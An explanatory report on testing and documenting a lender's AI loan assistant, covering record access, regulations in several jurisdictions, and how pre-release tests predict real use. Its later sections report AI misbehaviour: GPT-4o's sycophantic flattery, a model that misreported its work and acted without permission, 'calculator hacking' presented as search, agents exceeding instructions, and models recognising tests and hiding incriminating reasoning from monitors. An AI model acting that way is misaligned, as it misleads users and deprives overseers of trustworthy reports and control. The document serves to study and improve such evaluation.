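Logs of adversarial tests carry a different risk because they contain working attacks. A fraudster could learn from the lender's red-team log how to word a plea for relief. Unused test questions have to stay secret too. The ECP plans a mode that would let the software check replies against the expected answers while hiding those answers from developers.

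### Who should see the records?

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, explaining the purpose, methods, settings and limits of a test and disclosing any conflicts of interest. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to routinely release logs of their internal tests, with restrictions where necessary.

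The best argument for publication is that outsiders find mistakes. Two teams independently found faults in τ-bench because its tasks and answer keys were public. Most results never get such a check. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

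The argument for restricting access is strongest for attacks and unused test questions, where publication can destroy the value of the test. ISED warns that developers could use published questions to generate similar training data, so holding back only a few questions would not do much good. It suggests deciding what to share according to the reader. The lender could apply that advice like this:

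| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, methods, thresholds, results with margins of error, and who did the testing |
| Regulators and independent auditors | Full logs under secure conditions, with personal details removed unless they are needed |
| The assistant's developers | Failures they have to fix, including successful attacks, but not the questions for the next final test |

The lender can also publish a timestamped hash of the full record while keeping the record private. An auditor who later gets access to the record can then confirm that it hasn't changed since the lender announced the results.

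## What do laws and regulators require to be tested and kept?

So far the lender has decided what to test, what to keep and whom to show it to, but in some places the law governs part of this. The EU will require certain kinds of evidence but no particular score, while China has published numbers of test questions and passing scores. US bank regulators have left generative AI out of their main guidance on models.

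### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest testing duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the amended timetable given with *Article 18* of the Act.

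Answering questions about cards is not on the Annex III list. Recommending payment relief might be, because the assistant judges whether a customer can afford her repayments. But a lawyer could argue that this isn't an assessment of creditworthiness, since she already has the loan. The lender should get advice on this early, because it can't log tests after it has run them.

Most duties fall on the provider. An organisation is a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so the lender would probably be the provider of its assistant even though another company trained the model. Systems already in use on the starting date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The lender released its assistant in November 2026, but switching to a new model in 2028 could bring it under the rules.

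Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" (pass marks) that they have defined before testing. The Act lets providers choose the thresholds, but they must suit the system's purpose.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain. The table matches the main testing requirements with the lender's own records.

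| Annex IV requirement | What the lender could supply |
|---|---|
| Metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts | The measures in its test plan |
| An explanation of why the metrics suit this system | Its reasons for choosing equal opportunity over the impact ratio |
| Expected accuracy overall and for specific groups | Results broken down by age and language |
| The test data and its main characteristics | The test questions and how staff sampled them |
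| Test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | Full logs and the release approval |
| Relevant changes over the system's life | The version history, including replaced policy documents |
| A plan for monitoring the system after release | Nothing yet |

Annex IV sets no sample size and doesn't require a margin of error. A provider could test a system on 30 easy questions, sign the report and have a document for every heading. The provider must at least explain its metrics, which gives an inspector a way to challenge a weak test. The signature also identifies who was responsible.

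Repeat consistency and paraphrase consistency don't appear in the annex by name. The lender could reasonably report both under robustness, along with its results for hostile prompts.

### Ten years for test records, six months for operating logs

*Article 18* requires providers to keep the technical documentation and the documents that describe their quality management for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Annex IV includes test logs in the technical documentation, so providers must keep those for ten years too. Financial institutions that already have to keep governance records under EU financial law store the technical documentation with those records. Each member state decides how the documents remain available if a provider goes bankrupt.

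Operating logs are automatic records of events that occur while people use a system. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period.

The customer who complained about the payment holiday used the assistant in August 2027 and complained in November, so a log kept for six months would still have existed. If she had waited until March, the lender might have deleted it, leaving no record of what the assistant told her. The lender should therefore keep conversations for as long as customers can bring complaints, unless data protection law requires it to delete them sooner.

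Providers keep the technical documentation available to national authorities, but Article 18 doesn't give the public a right to see it. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision, but this doesn't entitle them to the test logs.

### Records that model developers must keep

The lender also depends on tests the model's developer ran. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

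Developers that sign this chapter agree to evaluate such models and report to the EU's AI Office before release. The report must include results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can request more. Developers keep descriptions of the evaluations and their results for at least ten years. Random selection prevents a developer from showing only its best examples, but five samples are too few to check a score. If a grader were wrong about one answer in ten, five samples would contain no grading mistakes 59% of the time.

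California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, also applies to developers of the most advanced models. The largest of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

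*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. This approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The safety chapter and SB 53 deal with dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks, so they are little help to the lender with payment relief. A model could pass all the evaluations for those dangers and still give the wrong number of months.

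### China's question banks and pass marks

China has published a much more specific standard for generative AI services offered to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it supports the official process for filing and registering services. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

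The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "socialist core values" and includes violence, false information and incitement to subvert state power. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as finance and medicine.

Providers build three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. Assessors then draw random samples from them.

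| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the main requirements. The sizes of the banks and samples, and the two marks for refusals, are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

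Like the lender's own tests, the standard checks both that a model refuses the questions it should refuse and that it answers the ones it should answer. The bank of questions it should answer covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. For a model built for a narrow field, irrelevant subjects can be left out of this bank, but they must then go into the bank of questions it should refuse. A loan assistant in China would therefore be tested on whether it declines to discuss history.

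The 90% mark applies to the average across all 31 risks. The bank needs only 20 questions on each of the less prominent risks, such as violating people's rights over their personal information. If a bank of 2,000 has 20 questions on one of these risks, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and a service could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point.

Chance also affects results near the pass mark. A service whose true rate is 89% would reach 90% on a sample of 1,000 about one time in six. The standard requires one check by people and one by software. This makes a lucky pass less likely, but only if the two checks use different samples.

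The State Administration for Market Regulation also expects safety assessment records after every important model update, although the main requirements don't specify how many years to keep them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, is unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

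### What US bank regulators have done about generative AI

US banks have long had guidance on testing statistical models, such as those for credit scoring. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the main 2011 document. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes good practice as testing a model before its first use, comparing its output with real outcomes and keeping adequate documentation. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

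A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. If the lender were a US bank and redesigned its assistant so that a language model extracted the facts and ordinary software applied the relief policy, both parts would probably fall outside the guidance.

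Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

Commentators in the trade press argued that banks can't wait for more detailed rules. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still deal with the risks despite the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to sort out many of the problems themselves, especially with agents.

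The agencies have since paid more attention to generative AI, but haven't imposed a fixed set of tests:

- In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the three agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.
- By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination, as Tolomia (2026) reports, citing Reuters. The agencies were mainly gathering facts and had not mandated specific practices.
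- In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.
- On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI.

"Super intelligence" here is the US government's new official term for AI and its future promise. It doesn't mean that banks are using machines more intelligent than people. The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework's 16 components include testing and "documentation and auditability". Examiners focus on what could happen if a system fails, not on how sophisticated it is, so a simple program that can move money may need closer control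 than an advanced model that drafts internal memos.

The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework still shows banks what an examiner may ask about. Before release, for example, a bank may document what its system is for, what it must not do, which data it can use and when a person has to step in. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The lender's test plan already contains much of this.

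### Bias tests and Regulation B

Ordinary lending law applies whether or not a bank uses AI. Regulation B, which implements the US ban on credit discrimination, covers existing loans as well as new ones. It doesn't require lenders to test for bias, but it has a special rule for those that choose to.

A lender can withhold the results of a qualifying "self-test" from regulators and people who sue it if it takes corrective action when the test shows a probable violation. The test must create information that isn't already in the loan files, so comparing invented requests with different names might qualify, but a statistical analysis of past decisions wouldn't. The lender must keep information about the self-test for 25 months.

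This secrecy exists because lenders may avoid looking for discrimination if the results could be used against them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test was any good. The EU takes nearly the opposite approach by making metrics for discriminatory impacts part of the documentation that authorities can request.

### Singapore's financial guidelines

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI guidelines for financial institutions on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover all forms of AI, and Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms can adapt their approach to their own risks.

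The guidelines take effect in two stages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The requirements for oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. Those for controls over an AI system's life cycle, from development through use, apply a year later. MAS's November 2025 consultation draft proposed a 12-month transition, according to Linklaters' *Singapore*, so firms have an extra year for the second stage. The life cycle controls in that draft included evaluation and testing.

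Financial institutions remain accountable for AI that another company develops or operates for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). To answer MAS's questions about a bad recommendation, a lender in Singapore would therefore need its own test results or a contract that gave it access to the developer's. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

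### Political neutrality in US government contracts

A government can also demand evidence as a customer. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04 on federal purchases of language models. It followed an executive order requiring the models agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

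At a minimum, agencies have to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. If they need more detail, they can ask about the system prompt, filters and results of bias evaluations. The memorandum doesn't prescribe a test or a score for neutrality.

A vendor's score will depend on what its grader counts as neutral, as it does in the developers' own tests of political bias. An agency that wants to compare two vendors would therefore have to test both models itself. The rules affect a private lender only indirectly, for instance if its supplier starts publishing more information to win federal contracts.

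### Two companies that advertised their accuracy

A company that advertises a test result may have to prove it, even where no law requires testing. Two US cases were based on ordinary consumer protection law.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a fine.

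Under the five-year settlement, Pieces must explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

A company would need about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors to support a severe-error rate below one in 100,000, according to the rule of three. Someone would also have to check those summaries carefully enough to notice a severe error. The company could also lower its reported rate by defining "severe" more narrowly.

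Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the underlying model had been trained mainly on academic writing, and that independent tests on general text found it only 53% accurate. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado may not claim that such products are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers about the order, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years. Although the case was about a detector, the lender could make the same mistake with its chatbot by testing it only on questions in standard English and advertising the score to all its customers.

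### How the requirements compare

The table compares the regimes that specify tests or records in some detail.

| Rules | Subject of the tests | Records and period | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, discriminatory impacts | Test logs and reports for 10 years; operating logs for at least 6 months | National authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Systemic risks from advanced models | Descriptions of evaluations and results for at least 10 years | The EU's AI Office |
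| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from advanced models | Unredacted versions of published documents for 5 years | The public, except for redacted parts |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 content risks and refusals | Assessment records after important updates; no period in the main requirements | Regulators and assessors |
| US Regulation B | Discrimination, if the lender chooses to test | Information about self-tests for 25 months | The lender, if the privilege applies |

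Of these, only the EU's high-risk rules would clearly require the lender to keep its full test logs for years. A lender in several countries could keep its logs that long everywhere, provided it first removed customers' personal data. This would be simpler than running separate archives.

### Paperwork or missing evidence?

One objection to fixed requirements is that organisations will produce documents instead of finding faults. Annex IV is open to this objection because even a poor test can produce a complete set of signed reports. A small lender might also spend its limited budget on documentation when another week of red teaming would help its customers more.

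Fixed requirements also become outdated. Regulators kept the 2011 guidance on bank models for 15 years, then decided that generative AI was changing too fast to include in its replacement. China's standard partly addresses this by requiring new questions every month, but its pass marks stay the same however much models improve. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to revise it regularly.

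The opposing argument is that voluntary records are often incomplete, and are most likely to be missing when they are embarrassing. The review of public results described in the previous section found that almost all lacked a setting needed to repeat the test. An organisation that has discovered a serious fault also has a motive to delete the evidence. A regulator can correct an outdated form later but cannot recover deleted evidence.

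Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, but this depends on having people who can check what companies disclose. They think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

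The objection about ageing is much stronger against fixed tests and pass marks than against a duty to keep records. A list of 2,000 questions may be obsolete within a year, but if the inputs, outputs and grading instructions are kept, a better grader can score the old outputs again. Regulators could therefore require organisations to keep this evidence and justify their metrics, while letting the metrics change. They might still want fixed limits for the most dangerous failures, where leaving the choice to each organisation would be too risky.

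A duty to keep records doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. Under the EU's rules, an authority would normally have to ask for the file to learn that the lender had failed to retest its assistant.

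## How well do pre-deployment results predict behaviour in use?

A lender's system can pass every planned test and still give customers worse answers than it gave testers. Test prompts may not resemble real ones, customers may behave in ways the testers didn't expect, the system may change after release, and a model may respond differently when it detects that it is being tested. Few published studies measure the same system before and after release. Much of the best evidence comes from OpenAI, which has reported on its own failures and can compare its tests with a huge number of real conversations.

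### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used, and the new version turned out to be much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was released despite testing. Before a release, the company ran fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, along with safety tests that mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with the model. In an A/B test, the company then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

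The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

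OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together had made the model sycophantic. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test also relied partly on users' approval, so it was likely to reward the same fault. The lender would have the same problem if it judged its assistant by customer ratings, because a customer may prefer a reply that promises relief to one that explains the three-month limit.

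OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B test results look good. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the company's first statement lacking in detail, but he compared its longer follow-up to a good report on a service outage.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it did poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people would want. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when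 this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent, which the company had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour. A test that measured only task completion would probably have made the model look like an improvement.

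This time OpenAI had tests for the fault and gave them enough weight to stop a release. Its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI had raised its alignment thresholds that summer, after a security incident involving the company Hugging Face. A model that failed in September 2026 might therefore have passed a year earlier.

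The cancellation doesn't show that the tests were accurate, because the public never used the model, so there are no results from use to compare with the test results. A week earlier, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. Those incidents gave the company another reason to be cautious.

In both cases, the company that built the model also decided how much weight to give each result. The lender's plan has a similar weakness, since the head of customer lending approves the release and may be under pressure to launch on time. The lender could require a written answer to any tester's doubts and allow time to turn a vague doubt into a new test.

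### Replaying real conversations

Developers often test with prompts that they chose because they are difficult or have caused trouble before, so the results can't show how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried using ordinary conversations instead. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, followed these steps:

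1. Draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions and use them to estimate how common each kind of misbehaviour will be.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the rates.

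They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. To compare a predicted rate $r_1$ with the real rate $r_2$, they calculated

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates differed from real rates by a median factor of 1.5. A factor of 2 would mean that the prediction was either twice or half the real rate.

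Replayed conversations were also better than difficult prompts at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts, which is about the rate expected by chance. The sample is small, but the difference supports using real messages as test items.

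Some predictions were badly wrong, the worst being for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model. The rates still differed from those in real use, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live service.

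The lender can run the same check. If it replays last month's conversations through the version that customers were using, the error rate should be about the same as in the stored replies. A large difference would mean the test setup doesn't match the live application, perhaps because the test searches an older copy of the policy documents.

A model grader judged both the predictions and the outcomes, so the predicted and measured rates would still agree if it consistently missed one kind of misbehaviour. The study also left out business customers, companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. The lender's assistant reads uploaded letters, so its conversations are unlike those in the study.

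OpenAI also doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A lender would have far fewer conversations to replay, so it would still need red teaming to find rare but serious failures.

A new product has no past conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations, so even old chats from another source gave a rough forecast. Before its first release, the lender could similarly use messages that customers have already sent to its staff.

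### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has compared scripted tests with the way people use an application when left to themselves. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). There were three tasks, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk:

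- discussing a TV series without revealing the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information
- planning meals around a person's diet, for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias
- planning a trip, for confident false statements

NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, with red teamers who tried to break the rules, and with field testers who chatted until they felt they had the information they needed. Experts then read the conversations and answered questions about them, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

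*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) discusses one application for each task, with results from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The experts' rows in the table are averages of the scores in NIST (2025) on the five questions the experts answered for all three kinds of testing. The last row comes from the field testers' own questionnaires.

| Source of the score | Travel planner | TV assistant | Meal planner |
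|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, scripted prompts | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Experts, red teaming | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Experts, field testing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Field testers' own ratings | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because each column covers a different application and task. The scripted prompts made the travel planner look safer than it did in field testing, and made the meal planner look much worse.

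To explain the meal planner's results, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, that the model may have handled automated prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not have resembled the way people plan meals. Missed faults can't be the whole explanation, because the experts also gave the field conversations a much lower risk score. The script had only eight prompts for this task, all about hamburgers and hot dogs, and one asked for food "the more raw, the better".

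The TV assistant's last two rows show the opposite pattern, with users less satisfied than the experts. The typical field tester reported no breach of the rule against spoilers but gave the assistant middling marks for helpfulness and completeness.

The samples were small and the scores have no margins of error, so they don't show how far off scripted tests usually are. The field testers were also following NIST's instructions, not planning meals they had already decided to cook. In 111 of the 741 cases they judged in the first round, the experts couldn't decide whether an application had broken its rules.

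ARIA doesn't certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for similar evaluations. The lender could try a smaller version before release by having 20 customers ask the assistant their own questions, then grading those conversations with the same instructions as its scripted test.

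### Changes in users and in the system

Customers may start using a product for something new. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Customers also react to the product's replies. If a request for relief fails, a customer may reword it, add details or copy a message that worked for a friend. Williams and colleagues replaced only one reply in each conversation, so they couldn't observe such reactions directly.

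They estimated how much changes in conversations between releases affected their forecasts. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from the period when people used GPT-5.2, and then messages sent to GPT-5.4. If the test software had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The shift in conversations therefore caused less error than the mismatch between the test software and the live service, at least between two similar models. A product that gained a major new ability might attract very different requests.

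The system can also change while keeping the same name. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

Behaviour can also change between releases. For the typical kind of misbehaviour in the OpenAI study, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. For the kinds that changed most, the rate varied more between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the system prompt rather than from users. Whatever the cause, a score from the day of release may be out of date before the lender switches models.

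### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results won't predict its behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to read a conversation and classify it as a test or real use. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

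| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Stated that it was an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
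| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every traditional test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. But it didn't necessarily reason about being tested while answering, and on the maths questions it rarely reasoned about oversight.

How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on the kind of test. A model that recognises an accuracy test still has to find out how long the lender lets customers pause their payments, so a correct answer still shows that the assistant can find the policy. But the model could work harder than usual or do badly on purpose, so its score may be too high or too low. Unrealistic questions are probably a bigger problem for most accuracy tests.

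Bias tests are more vulnerable, because a model that recognises one may be able to treat everyone alike during the test. A clean result is therefore less trustworthy, as in the test where models ranked applicants side by side, but a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding a bias. Tests of hostile prompts and dishonesty have the same weakness, since a model can refuse or tell the truth while it is being tested and behave differently in use.

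A model's written reasoning may become less useful for detecting whether it has recognised a test. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is very aware of being evaluated and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If such a model doesn't mention a test in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Testing with replayed conversations helps because they look like real use.

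### Rerunning a saved test set

After a change to the model, system prompt or documents, the lender reruns its saved tests with the same questions, grading instructions, settings and number of runs. If the old version is still available, the testers retest it alongside the new one, because a hosted model or grader may have changed since the first results.

The testers first check whether the change has made any stored answers wrong. If the lender extended the limit on payment pauses from three months to four, an assistant that gave the new limit would fail the old test. They would correct the answer key and leave the affected questions out of the comparison between versions.

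Suppose the lender had followed this procedure in June 2027, when it replaced its loan policy and released version 1.4 of its assistant.

| Test | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: answers that pass | 95.5% | 97.3% | At least 95% |
| Equal treatment: pairs with the same recommendation | 98.5% | 98.5% | At least 98% |
| Hostile prompts: attacks that succeed | 3.5% | 3.0% | At most 5% |
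| Consistency: requests with ten matching recommendations | 96% | 96% | At least 95% |

Version 1.4 passes every test and appears slightly better. The testers then compare the 200 accuracy questions one by one, with five answers to each.

| Change from version 1.3 to 1.4 | Questions | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | 14 | +35 |
| Fewer correct answers | 5 | −17 |
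| No change | 181 | 0 |

The total rose from 955 correct answers to 973. But four of the five questions that got worse contained the words "payment holiday". Correct answers to those four fell from 20 out of 20 to 4 out of 20. The new policy file lacked the phrase that staff had added in November, so the search step retrieved the mortgage policy again. Restoring the phrase before release would have prevented the complaint in November 2027.

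The improvement in the average is also uncertain, since a paired comparison gives a range from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.2. The lender therefore has a clear fault to fix, but only weak evidence that the new version is better for customers overall.

Here the lender had changed only one file, so the cause was easy to find. If it changes the model, system prompt and documents together, it can't tell from testing the finished version which change caused a fault. Testing each change separately can miss faults that occur only in combination, as probably happened with GPT-4o. Three changes make eight possible versions, including the old one. The lender could try a small set of important questions on all eight and run the full tests only on the version it intends to release.

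### A snapshot as a baseline

Even if a test covers only one version at one time, its results are worth keeping after the system changes, because the lender needs them to tell whether the next version is better or worse. OpenAI had results for GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, and without them Jain could not have said that Astra had regressed.

Misbehaviour rates measured in one model can also be good predictions for the next. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. Their forecasts were closer for 11 kinds but no better overall. Of the 20 kinds, 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the forecasts were closer for 8 of these, but the old rate was usually closer for kinds that changed less.

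Those old rates came from real use, so to get an equivalent baseline, the lender has to grade a random sample of real replies soon after launch. Suppose 96% of answers pass in the pre-release test and 91% pass in use. If a later version scores 93% on the same test, the lender might expect about 88% in use, as long as customers ask similar questions. It can then grade another sample of real replies to check whether the five-point gap has stayed the same.
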